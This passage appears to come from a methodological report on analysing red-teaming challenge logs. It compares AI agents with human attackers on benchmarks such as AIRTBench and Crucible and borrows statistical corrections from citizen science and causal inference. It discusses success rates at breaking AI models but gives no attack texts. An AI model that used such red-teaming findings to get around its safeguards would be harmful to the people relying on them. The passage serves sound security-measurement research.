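Researchers also use challenge logs to compare people with autonomous AI agents. The result depends heavily on which people they use as the baseline. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 Crucible challenges to 12 language models that could write and run code. The models received the same instructions and starter code as human players. Nearly all had ten runs at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per run, and they were not allowed to give up.

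The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once. For 27 challenges, Dawson and colleagues also list how many people tried and how many succeeded. Their figures give three different comparisons:

| Attacker | Share of the 27 challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Typical volunteer (average of the challenges' solve rates) | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at least once in ten runs | 70% |
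| All volunteers together | 100% |

Claude did better than the typical volunteer but worse than the crowd. Neither comparison is quite fair, because volunteers could leave at any time and Claude had ten fresh starts. The volunteers were also not a purely human baseline, since about 85% of the people who attempted popcorn used automation, according to Mulla and colleagues, and nothing prevented players from asking a language model for help.

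Dawson and colleagues compare their agents with "human security researchers" and report that the agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient on hard challenges. People who solved the turtle challenge took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days, while Claude took 8.9 minutes. The human figure appears to include breaks, as Mulla and colleagues' solving times do. If so, a player who tried a challenge in January, set it aside and solved it in March would be recorded as taking about two months.

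A few people who return after a long break can greatly distort averages of this kind. The median time for successful Crucible players was between 1.5 and 22 minutes, depending on how Mulla and colleagues grouped them. The agents' times also leave out unsuccessful runs. Claude solved the turtle challenge in only one of its ten runs, so a user would on average have had to wait through several failures to get a solution. Agents were probably much faster than people at the challenges they could solve, but the factor of 5,000 is not a reliable estimate of the difference.

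Open hacking contests have a similar problem with the choice of baseline. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a contest in which AI teams, including two agents run by Palisade Research, competed with human teams. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of all registered teams, but only in the top 13% of those 158. Both percentages correspond to about 20th place.

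Counting every registered team makes the AI look better than it should, because some teams may never have opened a challenge. Leaving out every team with no solutions makes it look worse than it should, because that also removes teams that tried and failed. The fairest comparison group would be the teams that made at least one serious attempt.

The results also depend on which contest is chosen. Four of the seven agents in that contest solved 19 of its 20 challenges, but in another event, Cyber Apocalypse, three of Palisade's agents solved only 5, 3 and 2 of the 62 challenges.

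The AI teams in the first contest were about as fast as the best human teams. This surprised the researchers, who asked those human teams how they had kept up. The players credited their long experience as professional contestants, and one had spent years on internationally ranked teams. For a developer worried about skilled attackers, these top human teams are a more useful baseline than the average of all 403 teams.

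## What citizen science has learned from volunteers' records

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect or classify data. Birdwatchers, for instance, send in lists of what they saw, and ecologists use the lists to estimate where each species lives. Like players on a challenge platform, they decide where to go and how hard to look, and they differ greatly in skill.

*Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data* (Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues, 2021) describes three problems with volunteers' records. Volunteers favour places that are close to home, easy to reach or rich in wildlife. Their effort varies from one outing to the next. They may record only the species they care about. Each problem produces false absences, where a species lives in a place but nobody has recorded it. The equivalent on a challenge platform is a weakness that nobody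 has found yet.

### How eBird records effort

eBird is a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. By 2015 its more than 200,000 participants had submitted over 250 million observations, according to Kelling, Johnston and colleagues (2015), in *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?* Participants submit a checklist of the birds they recorded at one location. They also give the start time, how long they watched, how far they travelled and how many people were in the group.

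Finally, they state whether the list is complete, meaning it includes every bird they identified. If a complete list has no wood thrush, the observer did not identify one, whereas an observer with an incomplete list may have identified one and left it out. Johnston explains in *Using birdwatcher expertise to make every bird count* that a beginner's short list still counts as complete if it includes every bird the beginner could identify.

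Johnston and colleagues tested how much this extra information helps by giving models different amounts of it. The models used 2018 checklists from the southeastern United States to predict where people had recorded two species in 2017. For the wood thrush, which has a distinctive song, complete checklists brought the largest improvement. For the chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal bird, the largest improvement came from including the time of day and the other measures of effort. Thinning the records from heavily visited places made little difference, although the researchers expect it to matter more in other settings.

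Challenge platforms log failures automatically, so their data resemble complete checklists in this respect. A file that contains only the prompts players chose to upload, such as HackAPrompt's scored submissions, is more like a list of favourite sightings. The number of attempts and the time spent correspond to a birdwatcher's hours and kilometres. But platform logs usually lack information that eBird requests from birdwatchers, such as how many people took part. An operator could ask players at the end of a session whether they had worked in a team or used a script. Such answers would have spared Mulla and colleagues much of the work of inferring methods from timing and message counts. Johnston and colleagues note that eBird has kept participation high despite its questions.

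### Estimating skill from a species list

eBird doesn't test its volunteers, so Kelling and colleagues estimated their skill from the checklists themselves. The longer people watch, the more species they record, but the list grows more slowly as fewer new species remain to be found. A skilled observer's list should grow faster than a beginner's in the same conditions. In simplified form, their model is:

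log(expected species) = average effect of time spent + effect of conditions + observer's baseline + observer's rate × hours + effect of experience

The conditions include season, habitat, time of day, distance travelled and group size. The researchers used the fitted model to predict how many species each person would report on the same imaginary outing, a one-hour, one-kilometre walk starting at 7 a.m. on 1 September. That number is the person's skill index, a form of standardisation that compares people as if they had all made the same search.

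The index passed several checks. Observers the researchers knew to be experts always ranked in the top quarter. Observers in the top and bottom quarters reported conspicuous birds such as the blue jay at similar rates, but their rates differed widely for birds that are hard to identify or that people mostly find by sound. Kelling and colleagues also added the index to 120 models of where birds occur, covering 20 species in each of six regions. Predictions improved in 93% of the models on one measure of accuracy and in 88% on another.

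A later paper that used the index, *Estimates of observer expertise improve species distributions from citizen science data* (2017), found that reporting rates rose steadily with observers' skill for 197 of 200 species. Skill affected the chance of detecting a bird about as much as the length of the outing did, but accounting for skill only slightly changed the estimates of where the birds lived.

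A factor can strongly affect individual records without distorting the overall conclusion. Observer skill, for example, biases a map if skilled observers favour particular places. Likewise, player skill biases a comparison of attack methods if skilled players favour one method, which is the main concern with Crucible's script users.

eBird also has little data per person. The median eBird participant in the top quarter had submitted only four to nine checklists, depending on the region, compared with two challenges for the median Crucible player. But a checklist provides information about many species, while a challenge is only solved or unsolved, so estimates of skill would be much less precise for Crucible players.

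Skill also changes over time. Kelling and colleagues found that people reported more species as they submitted more checklists, and improved fastest at the start. The slowdown is partly built into their model, which uses the logarithm of the number of checklists, though this fitted better than the alternatives they tried. In *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections reveals diverse patterns of change*, Crowley, Auer and colleagues (2026) instead let each observer's detection rate rise or fall from year to year, since people may learn, age or adopt new tools. For most species, this predicted sightings better than a more restrictive measure. Red teaming players' skill could also change abruptly when they start using a language model to write their attacks, and a single lifetime score would miss that change.

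### Separating absence from missed detection

An occupancy model uses repeated visits to estimate how many sites have a species, including sites where every visitor missed it. In *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) applied such a model to volunteers' records from 32 wetland sites in Maryland. They estimated that 49% of the sites had American toads, which was 44% higher than the share of sites where volunteers had recorded them. For spring peepers, a small frog, the estimate was 85%, barely above the observed 83%.

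An invented example shows how this works. Suppose volunteers visit each of 100 ponds twice and listen for toads.

| Result | Number of ponds |
|---|---|
| Toads heard on both visits | 18 |
| Toads heard on the first visit only | 12 |
| Toads heard on the second visit only | 12 |
| Toads never heard | 58 |

Volunteers heard toads at 30 ponds on the first visit, so those ponds had toads. On the second visit, they heard them again at 18 of the 30. The chance of hearing toads at a pond that has them is therefore about 60% per visit, and the chance of missing them twice is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The 42 ponds where volunteers heard toads at least once should then be about 84% of all the ponds that have them. Dividing 42 by 0.84 gives 50 ponds, so toads were probably present at eight of the 58 ponds where volunteers heard none.

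The calculation assumes that toads neither arrive nor leave between visits, that one visit's result does not affect the next, and that nobody mistakes another animal for a toad. It also assumes that toads are equally easy to hear at every pond that has them. Suppose instead that volunteers always hear them at 25 of the 50 ponds but on only one visit in five at the other 25. Over two visits, they would hear toads at 34 ponds on average, including 26 where they heard them both times. The same calculation would then give a total of about 35 ponds instead of the true 50.

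For red teaming, each pond becomes a target system and each visit becomes one player's whole effort against it. A system that nobody has broken may be secure, or its attackers may have missed the weakness. Johnston and colleagues use a formula for the chance that at least one of several visits detects a species that is present:

cumulative detectability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance of detection on the first visit, p₂ on the second, and so on. When all the chances are equal, the formula is the same as the one for K tries at one target. To check their occupancy estimates, Johnston and colleagues used only sites where the formula gave at least 90%, because a species not recorded at such a site was probably absent.

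A similar standard would help anyone who wants to call a system unbroken. On Crucible's hardest challenge, 4% of players succeeded. If similar players attacked a system with an equally well-hidden weakness, it would take 57 of them to have a 90% chance that at least one would find it. Ten failures would be poor evidence of security, since ten players would all miss the weakness about two-thirds of the time.

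An occupancy model would still struggle with Crucible-like data, because challenges vary in difficulty even more than ponds vary in loudness. The share of players who solved a challenge ranged from 4% to 95%, so the model would tend to count some very hard targets as unbreakable. There may also be no clear equivalent of an empty pond, because a language model's replies are partly random. A system may have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each attempt, which would be negligible to a person typing but could matter to someone with a large computing budget. For security purposes, reporting how much effort failed to find a weakness is more useful than declaring the weakness absent. Sharma and colleagues came close to this when they estimated how many hours participants had spent without finding a universal jailbreak.

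### Testing the corrections on simulated data

Ecologists rarely know the true number of sites a species occupies, so they can't easily tell from real records which correction for biased recording works. In *Statistics for citizen science*, Isaac, van Strien and colleagues (2014) therefore simulated 1,000 sites over ten years, with one species of interest that lived at about half of them and did not spread or decline. They also simulated volunteers who recorded the species with various kinds of bias. They ran 11 methods of analysis on 1,000 simulated datasets for each kind of bias and counted how often each method produced a trend that did not exist.

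| Change in the simulated recording | Equivalent on a challenge platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The number of visits doubles | More people join | Only the simplest method, which counts sites with sightings, did badly |
| The mix of sites visited shifts | Players move towards weaker or stronger targets | Most methods did much worse |
| More volunteers submit very short lists | More casual players make a few attempts and leave | Several simple methods failed |
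| The species becomes easier to detect | Someone publishes a trick that exposes an existing weakness | Only the two occupancy models were robust |
| Half of the other species decline | Other targets become harder to break | Methods that used the length of the list as a measure of effort failed |

The most elaborate occupancy model did best overall. It corrected for missed detections, uneven coverage of sites and the length of each list. But when short lists became more common, its false alarm rate rose to about eight times its low rate under steady recording. A simpler occupancy model performed well under the same change, so adding corrections didn't always help. Isaac and colleagues concluded that no method was wholly robust, though some were good enough to be useful.

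Under most of the biased conditions, the false alarms became more common as the number of records grew. A bias that often isn't statistically significant in a small dataset, because there are too few records, becomes significant as records are added, and an analyst can easily mistake it for a real change.

Researchers could test methods for analysing platform logs in the same way. They could simulate thousands of players for whom scripts make no difference, let the persistent ones choose scripts more often, and see which analyses wrongly show that scripts help. The test takes little effort, and an analysis that fails it should not be used on real logs. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing because, as Isaac and colleagues warn, idealised simulations can differ from the way people actually collect records. They also recommend collecting a little more information at the outset, such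 as when a survey started and ended.

### Checking volunteers against experts

Galaxy Zoo began in 2007 as a website where volunteers sorted pictures of galaxies by shape. *Galaxy Zoo* (2008) reports more than 40 million classifications by about 100,000 people. Many volunteers classified each picture, and each answer counted as a vote. *Galaxy Zoo* (2011) reports an average of 38 votes per galaxy and a minimum of 20. Before counting votes, the team removed potentially malicious users, a tiny fraction of the total, and any repeat votes by one person on the same galaxy.

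The team also tried giving more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority. It calculated the majority view, adjusted the weights, and repeated the process. The weighted results were mostly similar to the unweighted ones. Such weighting rewards agreement even when the majority is wrong. If most volunteers mistook a faint spiral galaxy for an elliptical one, the few who classified it correctly would lose influence.

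The volunteers' answers usually matched those of professionals on ordinary galaxies. *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) reports 90% agreement with one professional catalogue. Willett, Lintott and Bamford (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, asked volunteers about finer details and found at least 90% agreement with professional astronomers. Agreement was lower in *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015), where experts and volunteers chose the same most popular answer for 74 of 100 sources. The organisers had deliberately included many difficult cases in that test, and the experts disagreed among themselves on at least one of them.

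How well volunteers perform generally depends on the task and on how a project supports them. *How Do Young Community and Citizen Science Volunteers Support Scientific Research* summarises an argument by Kosmala and colleagues (2016) that each project's data need their own assessment. They recommend methods including testing and training volunteers, having several people repeat the same task, checking results with experts, and correcting for known biases. *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information* reports that many volunteers can match professionals at some tasks with enough training, but complex tasks require much more training and supervision.

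The review *The academic impact of Open Science* counted 46 studies in which volunteers' data were at least as good as professionals', eight in which they were worse, and 24 with neutral or mixed results. These numbers are encouraging, but they may overstate how often volunteers match professionals, because projects with poor data may never publish a comparison. *Accuracy of long-term volunteer water monitoring data* points out that the professional data used as the standard can also be wrong.

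Galaxy Zoo is a better model for judging red teaming attacks than for making them. Several people could independently decide whether a reply breaks the rule, and an operator could measure how often they agree with experts, separately for typed and automated attacks. Majority voting would be a poor way to assess the attackers. When 96 players fail and four succeed, the four have shown that the system can be broken, but a scheme that rewards agreement would give them the least weight.

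### Why a very large sample can still be wrong

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error in a sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people in the population differ. The data defect correlation, ρ, measures how strongly being in the sample is correlated with the quantity of interest. If people who could break a system are more likely to join a platform than people who could not, ρ is positive and the platform's success rate is higher than the whole population's would be.

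Random sampling keeps the magnitude of ρ to around one divided by the square root of the population size, but it can be larger when people choose whether to take part. Using a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, responses from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

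COVID-19 vaccination surveys later provided a test, because official records gave the approximate true rate. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
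| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 percentage points |

Meng's formula gives a rough value of ρ for the Facebook survey. About 250,000 of 255 million adults responded, so √((1 − f) ÷ f) is about 32. With σ close to 0.5, an error of 0.17 implies a ρ of about 0.011. Even with a ρ this small, a random sample of eight or nine people would typically be about as accurate as the survey. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's responses in April 2021 were equivalent to a random sample of fewer than ten people.

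Statistical weighting did not solve the problem. The Census survey gave more weight to respondents from under-represented educational and racial groups but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the small Axios-Ipsos survey using only the Facebook survey's main variables, age and gender, it overestimated vaccination by two points, compared with 11 for Facebook at the same time. Most of the difference therefore came from how the surveys recruited people. Axios-Ipsos used a panel recruited by post from a list of home addresses, and gave internet access to members who had none.

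*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, accepts that large surveys don't solve every problem but objects to judging a survey by one number, the data defect correlation. That number, it says, doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for other purposes, such as tracking trends. This is a fair point about the measure, and the Facebook survey's organisers had advised caution with its overall percentages. But the two large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Their rankings of the states barely matched the CDC's in March 2021, although they matched much better by May.

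The same arithmetic applies to a challenge platform with a million players. Suppose 100 million people might attack a system and half of them could break it. If 1.2% of the people who could break it join the platform, along with 0.8% of those who could not, the platform will have a million players, and 60% of them will be able to break the system. The conventional margin of error would be about 0.1 points either way, but the estimate would be 10 points above the true figure of 50%. A random sample of 25 people would typically be about as accurate. A million attempts would be even weaker evidence than a million players, since the attempts might come from only a few hundred people.

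Operators can't calculate ρ from their own logs, because the logs cover only people who signed up. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it only because the CDC had counted vaccinations separately, and no agency counts potential attackers or records what they can break. Comparing two methods removes the problem only if the errors in both rates are equal. They may not be, since signing up can select for different abilities among people who use scripts and people who type their attacks by hand.

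Meng's formula applies to averages, but security teams often want to know about the best attacker. Meng notes in a footnote that nobody has worked out how to define a similar measure of data quality for the maximum of a population. Still, the direction of the selection effect is often clear. A platform that attracts unusually strong players will overstate the average attacker's success, but it is also more likely to find an attack that works.

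### Where the comparison with birdwatching fails

Ecologists adjust volunteers' records for hours spent watching so that differences in observation time don't distort the results. But adjusting for the number of attempts on a challenge platform may remove part of a script's benefit from the estimate, since much of a script's purpose is to make attempts easier.

Red teaming platforms also differ from birdwatching in how they reward success. Birdwatchers have favourites too, but a complete checklist includes common birds as well as rare ones, and seeing one species doesn't normally end the outing. Most Crucible players have no reason to continue once they have solved a challenge, so a short record may mean low effort or quick success. Prizes for shorter attacks can also keep players going after they have succeeded. Because the outcome partly determines how much effort players put in, analysts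 cannot treat that effort like the length of a planned walk.

Players also copy one another. The calculation that 57 players have a 90% chance of finding a well-hidden weakness assumes that they search independently. If all 57 try the same published trick, and it has a 4% chance of working on that system, their combined chance of success is still only 4%. Analysts could look for near-identical texts, but they could miss players who express the same idea in different words. Birdwatchers can share tips too, but a tip about where to find a rare bird does not affect whether the bird is there.

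Attacks can change their target, because a developer who sees one succeed may train the AI model to resist it or add a filter. Counting toads does not make them harder to hear. An occupancy model needs a period in which the site's status stays the same, and Johnston and colleagues used visits between 15 May and 30 June, within a single breeding season. A platform would need to group attempts by the exact version of the AI model and its defences. Otherwise, failed attempts after a repair would make the original weakness look harder to find than it was.

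Red teaming researchers can check a surprising success directly by resending the recorded attack, many times if necessary, to the same system or a different one, whereas a birdwatcher's brief glimpse of a sandpiper can't be repeated for a second observer.

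## Adjusting for skill and effort after the data are collected

Resending a recorded attack shows whether the text works, but not whether the player would have found it without a script. Players on Crucible chose whether to run scripts, and statistical adjustment is meant to correct for such choices using whatever else the log records. It can repair some faults in how Mulla and colleagues grouped and counted the attempts, but it can do much less about skill because the log records so little about the players.

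### Writing down the ideal experiment

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, advise researchers who can't run a randomised trial to write down the one they would have wanted. They then imitate each part of it as closely as their records allow. This is target trial emulation. Hernán and Robins's own example is a trial of hormone therapy and breast cancer, with a protocol in seven parts. A version for Crucible might look like this:

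| Part of the protocol | Ideal experiment on Crucible | What the log supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Players who can run a script and are about to make their first attempt at a challenge | The first attempt, but not whether the player can program |
| Methods compared | Type every attempt, or switch to a script after the tenth attempt if still playing | An inferred label for each session, from which researchers would have to work out when the player switched |
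| Assignment | A coin toss before the first attempt | The player's own choice, plus the challenge, the date and any earlier results to adjust for |
| Clock | Starts at the first attempt and stops at a solve or after seven days | A timestamp for every attempt |
| Outcome | A verified solve within seven days | A signed token for each solve |
| Effect of interest | The effect of being told to use a script, or of actually using one | Only the effect of using one, since nobody told players which method to use |
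| Analysis | Compare the share of players in each group who solved the challenge | The same comparison, adjusted for who chose each method |

The limits of ten attempts and seven days are arbitrary, and a real study would try others. Some limits are necessary, though, because an instruction to "use automation" doesn't tell the player when to start the script or whether typing is still allowed. The published comparison doesn't specify either, since it counts a pair as automated if the player ran a script at any point.

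A player who tries five challenges makes five first attempts, one at each. Hernán and Robins allow one person to enter several emulated trials in this way, as long as the margin of error accounts for the repeated entries.

The rows for the clock and the outcome can be filled in very well from the log, but the row for assignment is weak. Hernán and Robins write that researchers cannot successfully emulate random assignment if their database has too little information on confounders. They add that confounding may be especially serious when a treatment is compared with no treatment or usual care instead of with another treatment. Typing is the equivalent of usual care on Crucible, so comparisons with it may have this problem.

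Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because it may suggest a closer likeness to a trial than the data can provide. Careful design removes avoidable mistakes, but it cannot make people's own choices random.

### Starting the clock at the first attempt

Immortal time bias is an avoidable mistake that can arise whenever researchers group people by what they did after follow-up began, even if the data cover every confounder (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016, *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*). Crucible's labels group people this way, so comparisons based on them can have this bias.

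On the first attempt, a player who will later write a script looks the same as one who never will. *How to estimate the effect of treatment duration on survival outcomes* (Hernán, 2018) solves this problem in three steps called cloning, censoring and weighting.

Suppose players start 1,000 player–challenge pairs by typing. Within ten attempts, they solve 200 and give up on 500. Players switch to a script in 100 of the remaining 300 pairs and solve 40 of them. They keep typing in the other 200 and solve 80. The script makes no difference, since 40% of each group is solved. But labelling all the pairs by method gives a success rate of 40% for automation (40 of 100) and 31% for manual play (280 of 900).

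1. Cloning: the researchers copy every pair, and assign one copy to each of the two methods in the protocol. Early wins and early exits now count equally for both, because a player who stopped before the tenth attempt had not yet broken either rule.
2. Censoring: they stop following a copy once the player departs from its assigned method. The 200 pairs in which the player kept typing leave the script group, and the 100 with scripts leave the typing group.
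3. Weighting: the copies that remain stand in for those that left. Each of the 100 pairs with a script counts three times, and each of the 200 typed pairs counts one and a half times.

| | Script group | Typing group |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within ten attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Gave up within ten attempts | 500 | 500 |
| Solved later, after weighting | 40 × 3 = 120 | 80 × 1.5 = 120 |
| Total solved | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

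Cloning, censoring and weighting remove the false advantage only when all three are used. In Hernán's example of 12 imaginary patients, the treatment has no effect. Comparing two-year users with non-users gives a ratio of death rates of 0.89, as if the treatment saved lives. Cloning and censoring without weighting give 1.07, as if it were harmful. Adding weighting gives the correct ratio of 1.

The correction can be large in real data too. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, an apparently strong benefit. (A hazard ratio compares how fast an event happens in two groups.) When the same researchers followed the design of an actual trial, they got 1.12, compatible with the trial's result.

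Weighting assumes that the 100 players who switched were typical of all 300 who were still playing. Suppose they were stronger players who would have solved 60% of their pairs by either method. The script group's total would then be 200 + 180, or 38%, and a useless script would seem to add six points. The researchers could refine the weights with anything the log shows up to the switch, such as earlier solves or whether recent replies had come close to leaking the secret. They could not adjust for programming ability, which the log does not record.

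### Modelling skill and difficulty

Another approach is to estimate each player's skill from their results. Exam researchers use a simple model for this, which extends to attack methods with one extra term:

logit P = skill − difficulty + effect of method

P is the chance that the player solves the challenge, and logit P is the natural logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P). The logit is 0 when P is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. A player whose skill equals the challenge's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it by hand. If scripts have an effect of 1, using them raises that chance to 73%. If the challenge is two units harder, the same effect raises the chance from 12% to 27%.

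On this scale, the published gap between 69.5% and 47.6% is about 0.92. In the model, scripts account for only the part of this gap that differences in skill and difficulty do not explain. This holds only if skill is a single, stable quantity and players of equal skill facing equally difficult challenges choose their methods for reasons unrelated to their chances of success.

The adjustment also requires good estimates of skill, which Crucible can't provide for most players. About 41% of players never solved anything, so the estimate that best fits their results is infinitely low. Analysts usually assume that skill follows a bell curve and pull extreme estimates towards the average. This gives sensible estimates but leaves much of the real difference in skill uncorrected.

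For a rough calculation, suppose players' skill has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, and researchers estimate it from earlier challenges that each player had an even chance of solving. Adjusting for that estimate removes about a third of the bias from skill with two earlier results per player, and about 70% with ten. If skill explained the entire gap of 0.92 and researchers had two earlier results for everyone, the adjusted estimate of the scripts' effect would still be about 0.6. The median Crucible player attempted only two challenges in total, so many players have no earlier results.

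Giving each player a separate, unrestricted skill level avoids the assumption that skill follows a bell curve. But then direct evidence about the method's effect comes only from players who used one method on some challenges and the other method on others, and who solved some but not all of those challenges.

### Comparing players with themselves

Players who worked both with scripts and by hand allow a more direct comparison, because each person's scripted results can be compared with their own manual results. Stable traits such as programming ability, stubbornness and years of experience are the same on both sides, so the comparison controls for them without anyone having to measure them.

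Comparing a player's typed attempts with their scripted ones is biased if players switch methods because they are stuck, and the direction of the bias depends on which results the researchers compare. Within one challenge, every typed attempt before the switch to a script failed, because a success would have ended the work. A single scripted success is therefore enough to make scripts look better than typing.

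The same habit makes scripts look worse in comparisons across challenges. A player who runs scripts only on the challenges they could not solve by typing will have a perfect record for typing and a weaker one for scripts, however much the scripts helped. Adjusting for each challenge's average difficulty would not fix this, because the player's choice to use scripts depends on how hard the challenge was for them.

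Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing all of a player's attempts before their first script with all of their attempts afterwards, whether or not the later ones used a script. The dividing date is then fixed for each player, not chosen separately for each challenge. Practice would still be a confounder, because players have more experience by the later challenges. Tracking players who never wrote a script over the same number of challenges would give some idea of how much people improve without one.

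### Modelling each further attempt

A model of the time to a solve uses every attempt instead of one result per pair. It estimates h(k), the chance of solving the challenge at attempt k for a player who has not solved it before then. The share of players who would solve it within K attempts is:

share solved = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(K))

This is the formula for repeated attempts when the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. Players can also switch methods, because each attempt is assigned to the method the player was using at the time. The model can also include the challenge, the date and the player's earlier results.

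The model can count minutes instead of attempts, in which case the result also includes the speed of a script.

The main problem is how to count players who quit before solving a challenge. The standard method treats them as censored: it uses their attempts up to the point where they quit and assumes that they would then have done as well as those who stayed. Suppose 100 players start a challenge, 20 solve it in the first ten attempts, and 40 then quit. Of the 40 who continue, 20 solve it in the next ten attempts. The method estimates that 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, would have solved it within 20 attempts if nobody had quit.

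But people often quit because they have no idea what to try next. If only 10% of the quitters would have succeeded, the true figure is 44%. Without any assumption about quitters, the figure must lie between 40%, if none of them would have succeeded, and 80%, if all of them would have.

Mulla and colleagues report that Crucible players spent a median of 42 minutes on challenges they never solved, compared with 22 minutes on those they did. These times may include breaks, but they suggest that many players quit after a real effort had failed, which is some reason to worry about treating quitters as average. If manual players quit more often than script users, as seems likely, treating quitters this way would raise the manual estimate more than the automated one and so understate the advantage of scripts. Simply counting solved pairs, by contrast, includes any extra persistence in the scripts'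 advantage.

The analysis requires no such assumption about players who quit if it measures who solves the challenge within seven days, as the protocol specifies. A player who quits on the first day and doesn't return counts as not having solved it. Censoring players who quit is necessary only for estimating what would have happened if everyone had kept going.

### A check that the log allows

All three analyses assume that some set of players is comparable after adjustment for the available data. Researchers can partly test this assumption with a negative control, a comparison in which the method cannot have an effect. Hernán and Robins suggest checking whether hormone therapy appears to affect brain cancer or pneumonia, where no effect is expected. If an effect appears, the groups probably differed in some other way.

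On Crucible, the equivalent is to look at script users' results from before they wrote a script. The researchers would take players whose first script came on their second challenge or later, and look at their results on the challenges they had already finished by hand. They would compare these with the results of players who never ran a script, on the same challenges at about the same dates. A later script can't have caused an earlier solve, so a difference would point to skill, persistence or some other trait of the people who go on to use scripts.

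The earlier challenges must not include the one on which the player first used a script. Every typed attempt on that challenge before the switch failed, so including it would make future script users look unskilled. The comparison group should also include only players who went on to try another challenge. Otherwise it would include players who quit after three attempts, while every future script user, by definition, continued to another challenge.

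This check would also give a rough estimate of the share of challenges that script users would have solved by hand, which the comparison lacks. Any lead they had over other users before using scripts would suggest how much of the published gap comes from differences between the users rather than from the scripts.

Finding no difference would be weaker evidence. If only 100 of the people who later used scripts had attempted a suitable earlier challenge, the margin of error on their success rate would be about ten percentage points either way, enough to hide a sizeable difference in skill. Programming ability might also help with a database challenge even if it made no difference to typed attempts on simpler ones.

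Hernán and Robins describe a second check, which reverses the treatment. Among players who have already used scripts, it compares those who return to typing on their next challenge with those who do not. If starting and stopping the use of scripts both appeared to raise success, at least one of the comparisons would probably be unfair.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for a trait that nobody measured, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the result by itself. VanderWeele and Ding proposed a simple summary of this in 2017, called the E-value. If RR is the ratio of the two success rates, then:

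E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For Crucible, RR is 69.5 ÷ 47.6, or 1.46, and the E-value is about 2.3. A hidden trait could account for the whole ratio if it were 2.3 times as common in automated pairs as in manual ones and also made players 2.3 times as likely to solve a challenge. If both figures were below 2.3, the trait could not account for all of it.

One of the two can be smaller if the other is larger. Calling them a and b, the trait can explain the ratio only if:

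(a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1) is at least 1.46

In the earlier example, experts solved 80% of challenges and novices 45%, so b was about 1.8. Experts would then need to be at least 3.6 times as common among automated pairs, and they were more than nine times as common.

An E-value of 2.3 has to be compared with the likely effects of hidden traits, because it is not a probability that the result is safe. On Crucible, the association between expertise and running scripts (a) could plausibly be very large, since people who can't program will rarely run scripts. The association between expertise and success (b) is more limited, because nobody can solve more than 100% of challenges. If novices solve 45%, expertise can multiply their success by at most 2.2.

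The E-value also depends on choices that have little to do with the strength of the evidence. If researchers compare failure rates instead of success rates (52.4% for manual pairs and 30.5% for automated ones), the E-value is 2.8. If they standardise by challenge and leave out popcorn and deeptweak, the two challenges that no manual pair solved, the success rates become 71.0% and 53.7% and the E-value falls to 2.0.

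Finally, an E-value covers only confounding. Immortal time or mislabelled sessions could produce part of the gap even if script users and typists were equally skilled.

### Adjustments that experiments could check

In some fields, researchers have adjusted observational data and then compared the result with a randomised experiment on the same question. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes a well-known test of this kind, which the economist Robert LaLonde published in 1986. LaLonde used an experiment on a job training programme for disadvantaged workers. He compared the trained workers with people from separate surveys, one of them a large sample of the US population, and checked whether standard adjustments reproduced the experiment's result.

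*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) quotes LaLonde's 1986 conclusion that many of the procedures used to estimate the effect of a job training programme from observational data "do not replicate the experimentally determined results". A serious problem was that few people in the national comparison sample resembled the trainees, because most had no use for such a programme. The same paper notes that a 2015 reanalysis with newer methods did reproduce the experimental results. That is encouraging, but the correct answer had been public for almost 30 years, and a researcher with only observational data would not have had it as a guide.

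Advertising gives a much larger test. In a Facebook experiment, a random control group never sees the campaign's adverts, while the test group may see them. To imitate an ordinary campaign, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen the adverts with those who had not. These people tend to differ, partly because those who see an advert spend more time online and partly because Facebook shows adverts to people it expects to respond.

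The 2018 paper covered 15 advertising campaigns, each with 2 million to 140 million users. In half of them, every method of adjustment missed the true effect on purchases by a factor of three. The methods usually overestimated the effect, but sometimes they greatly underestimated it.

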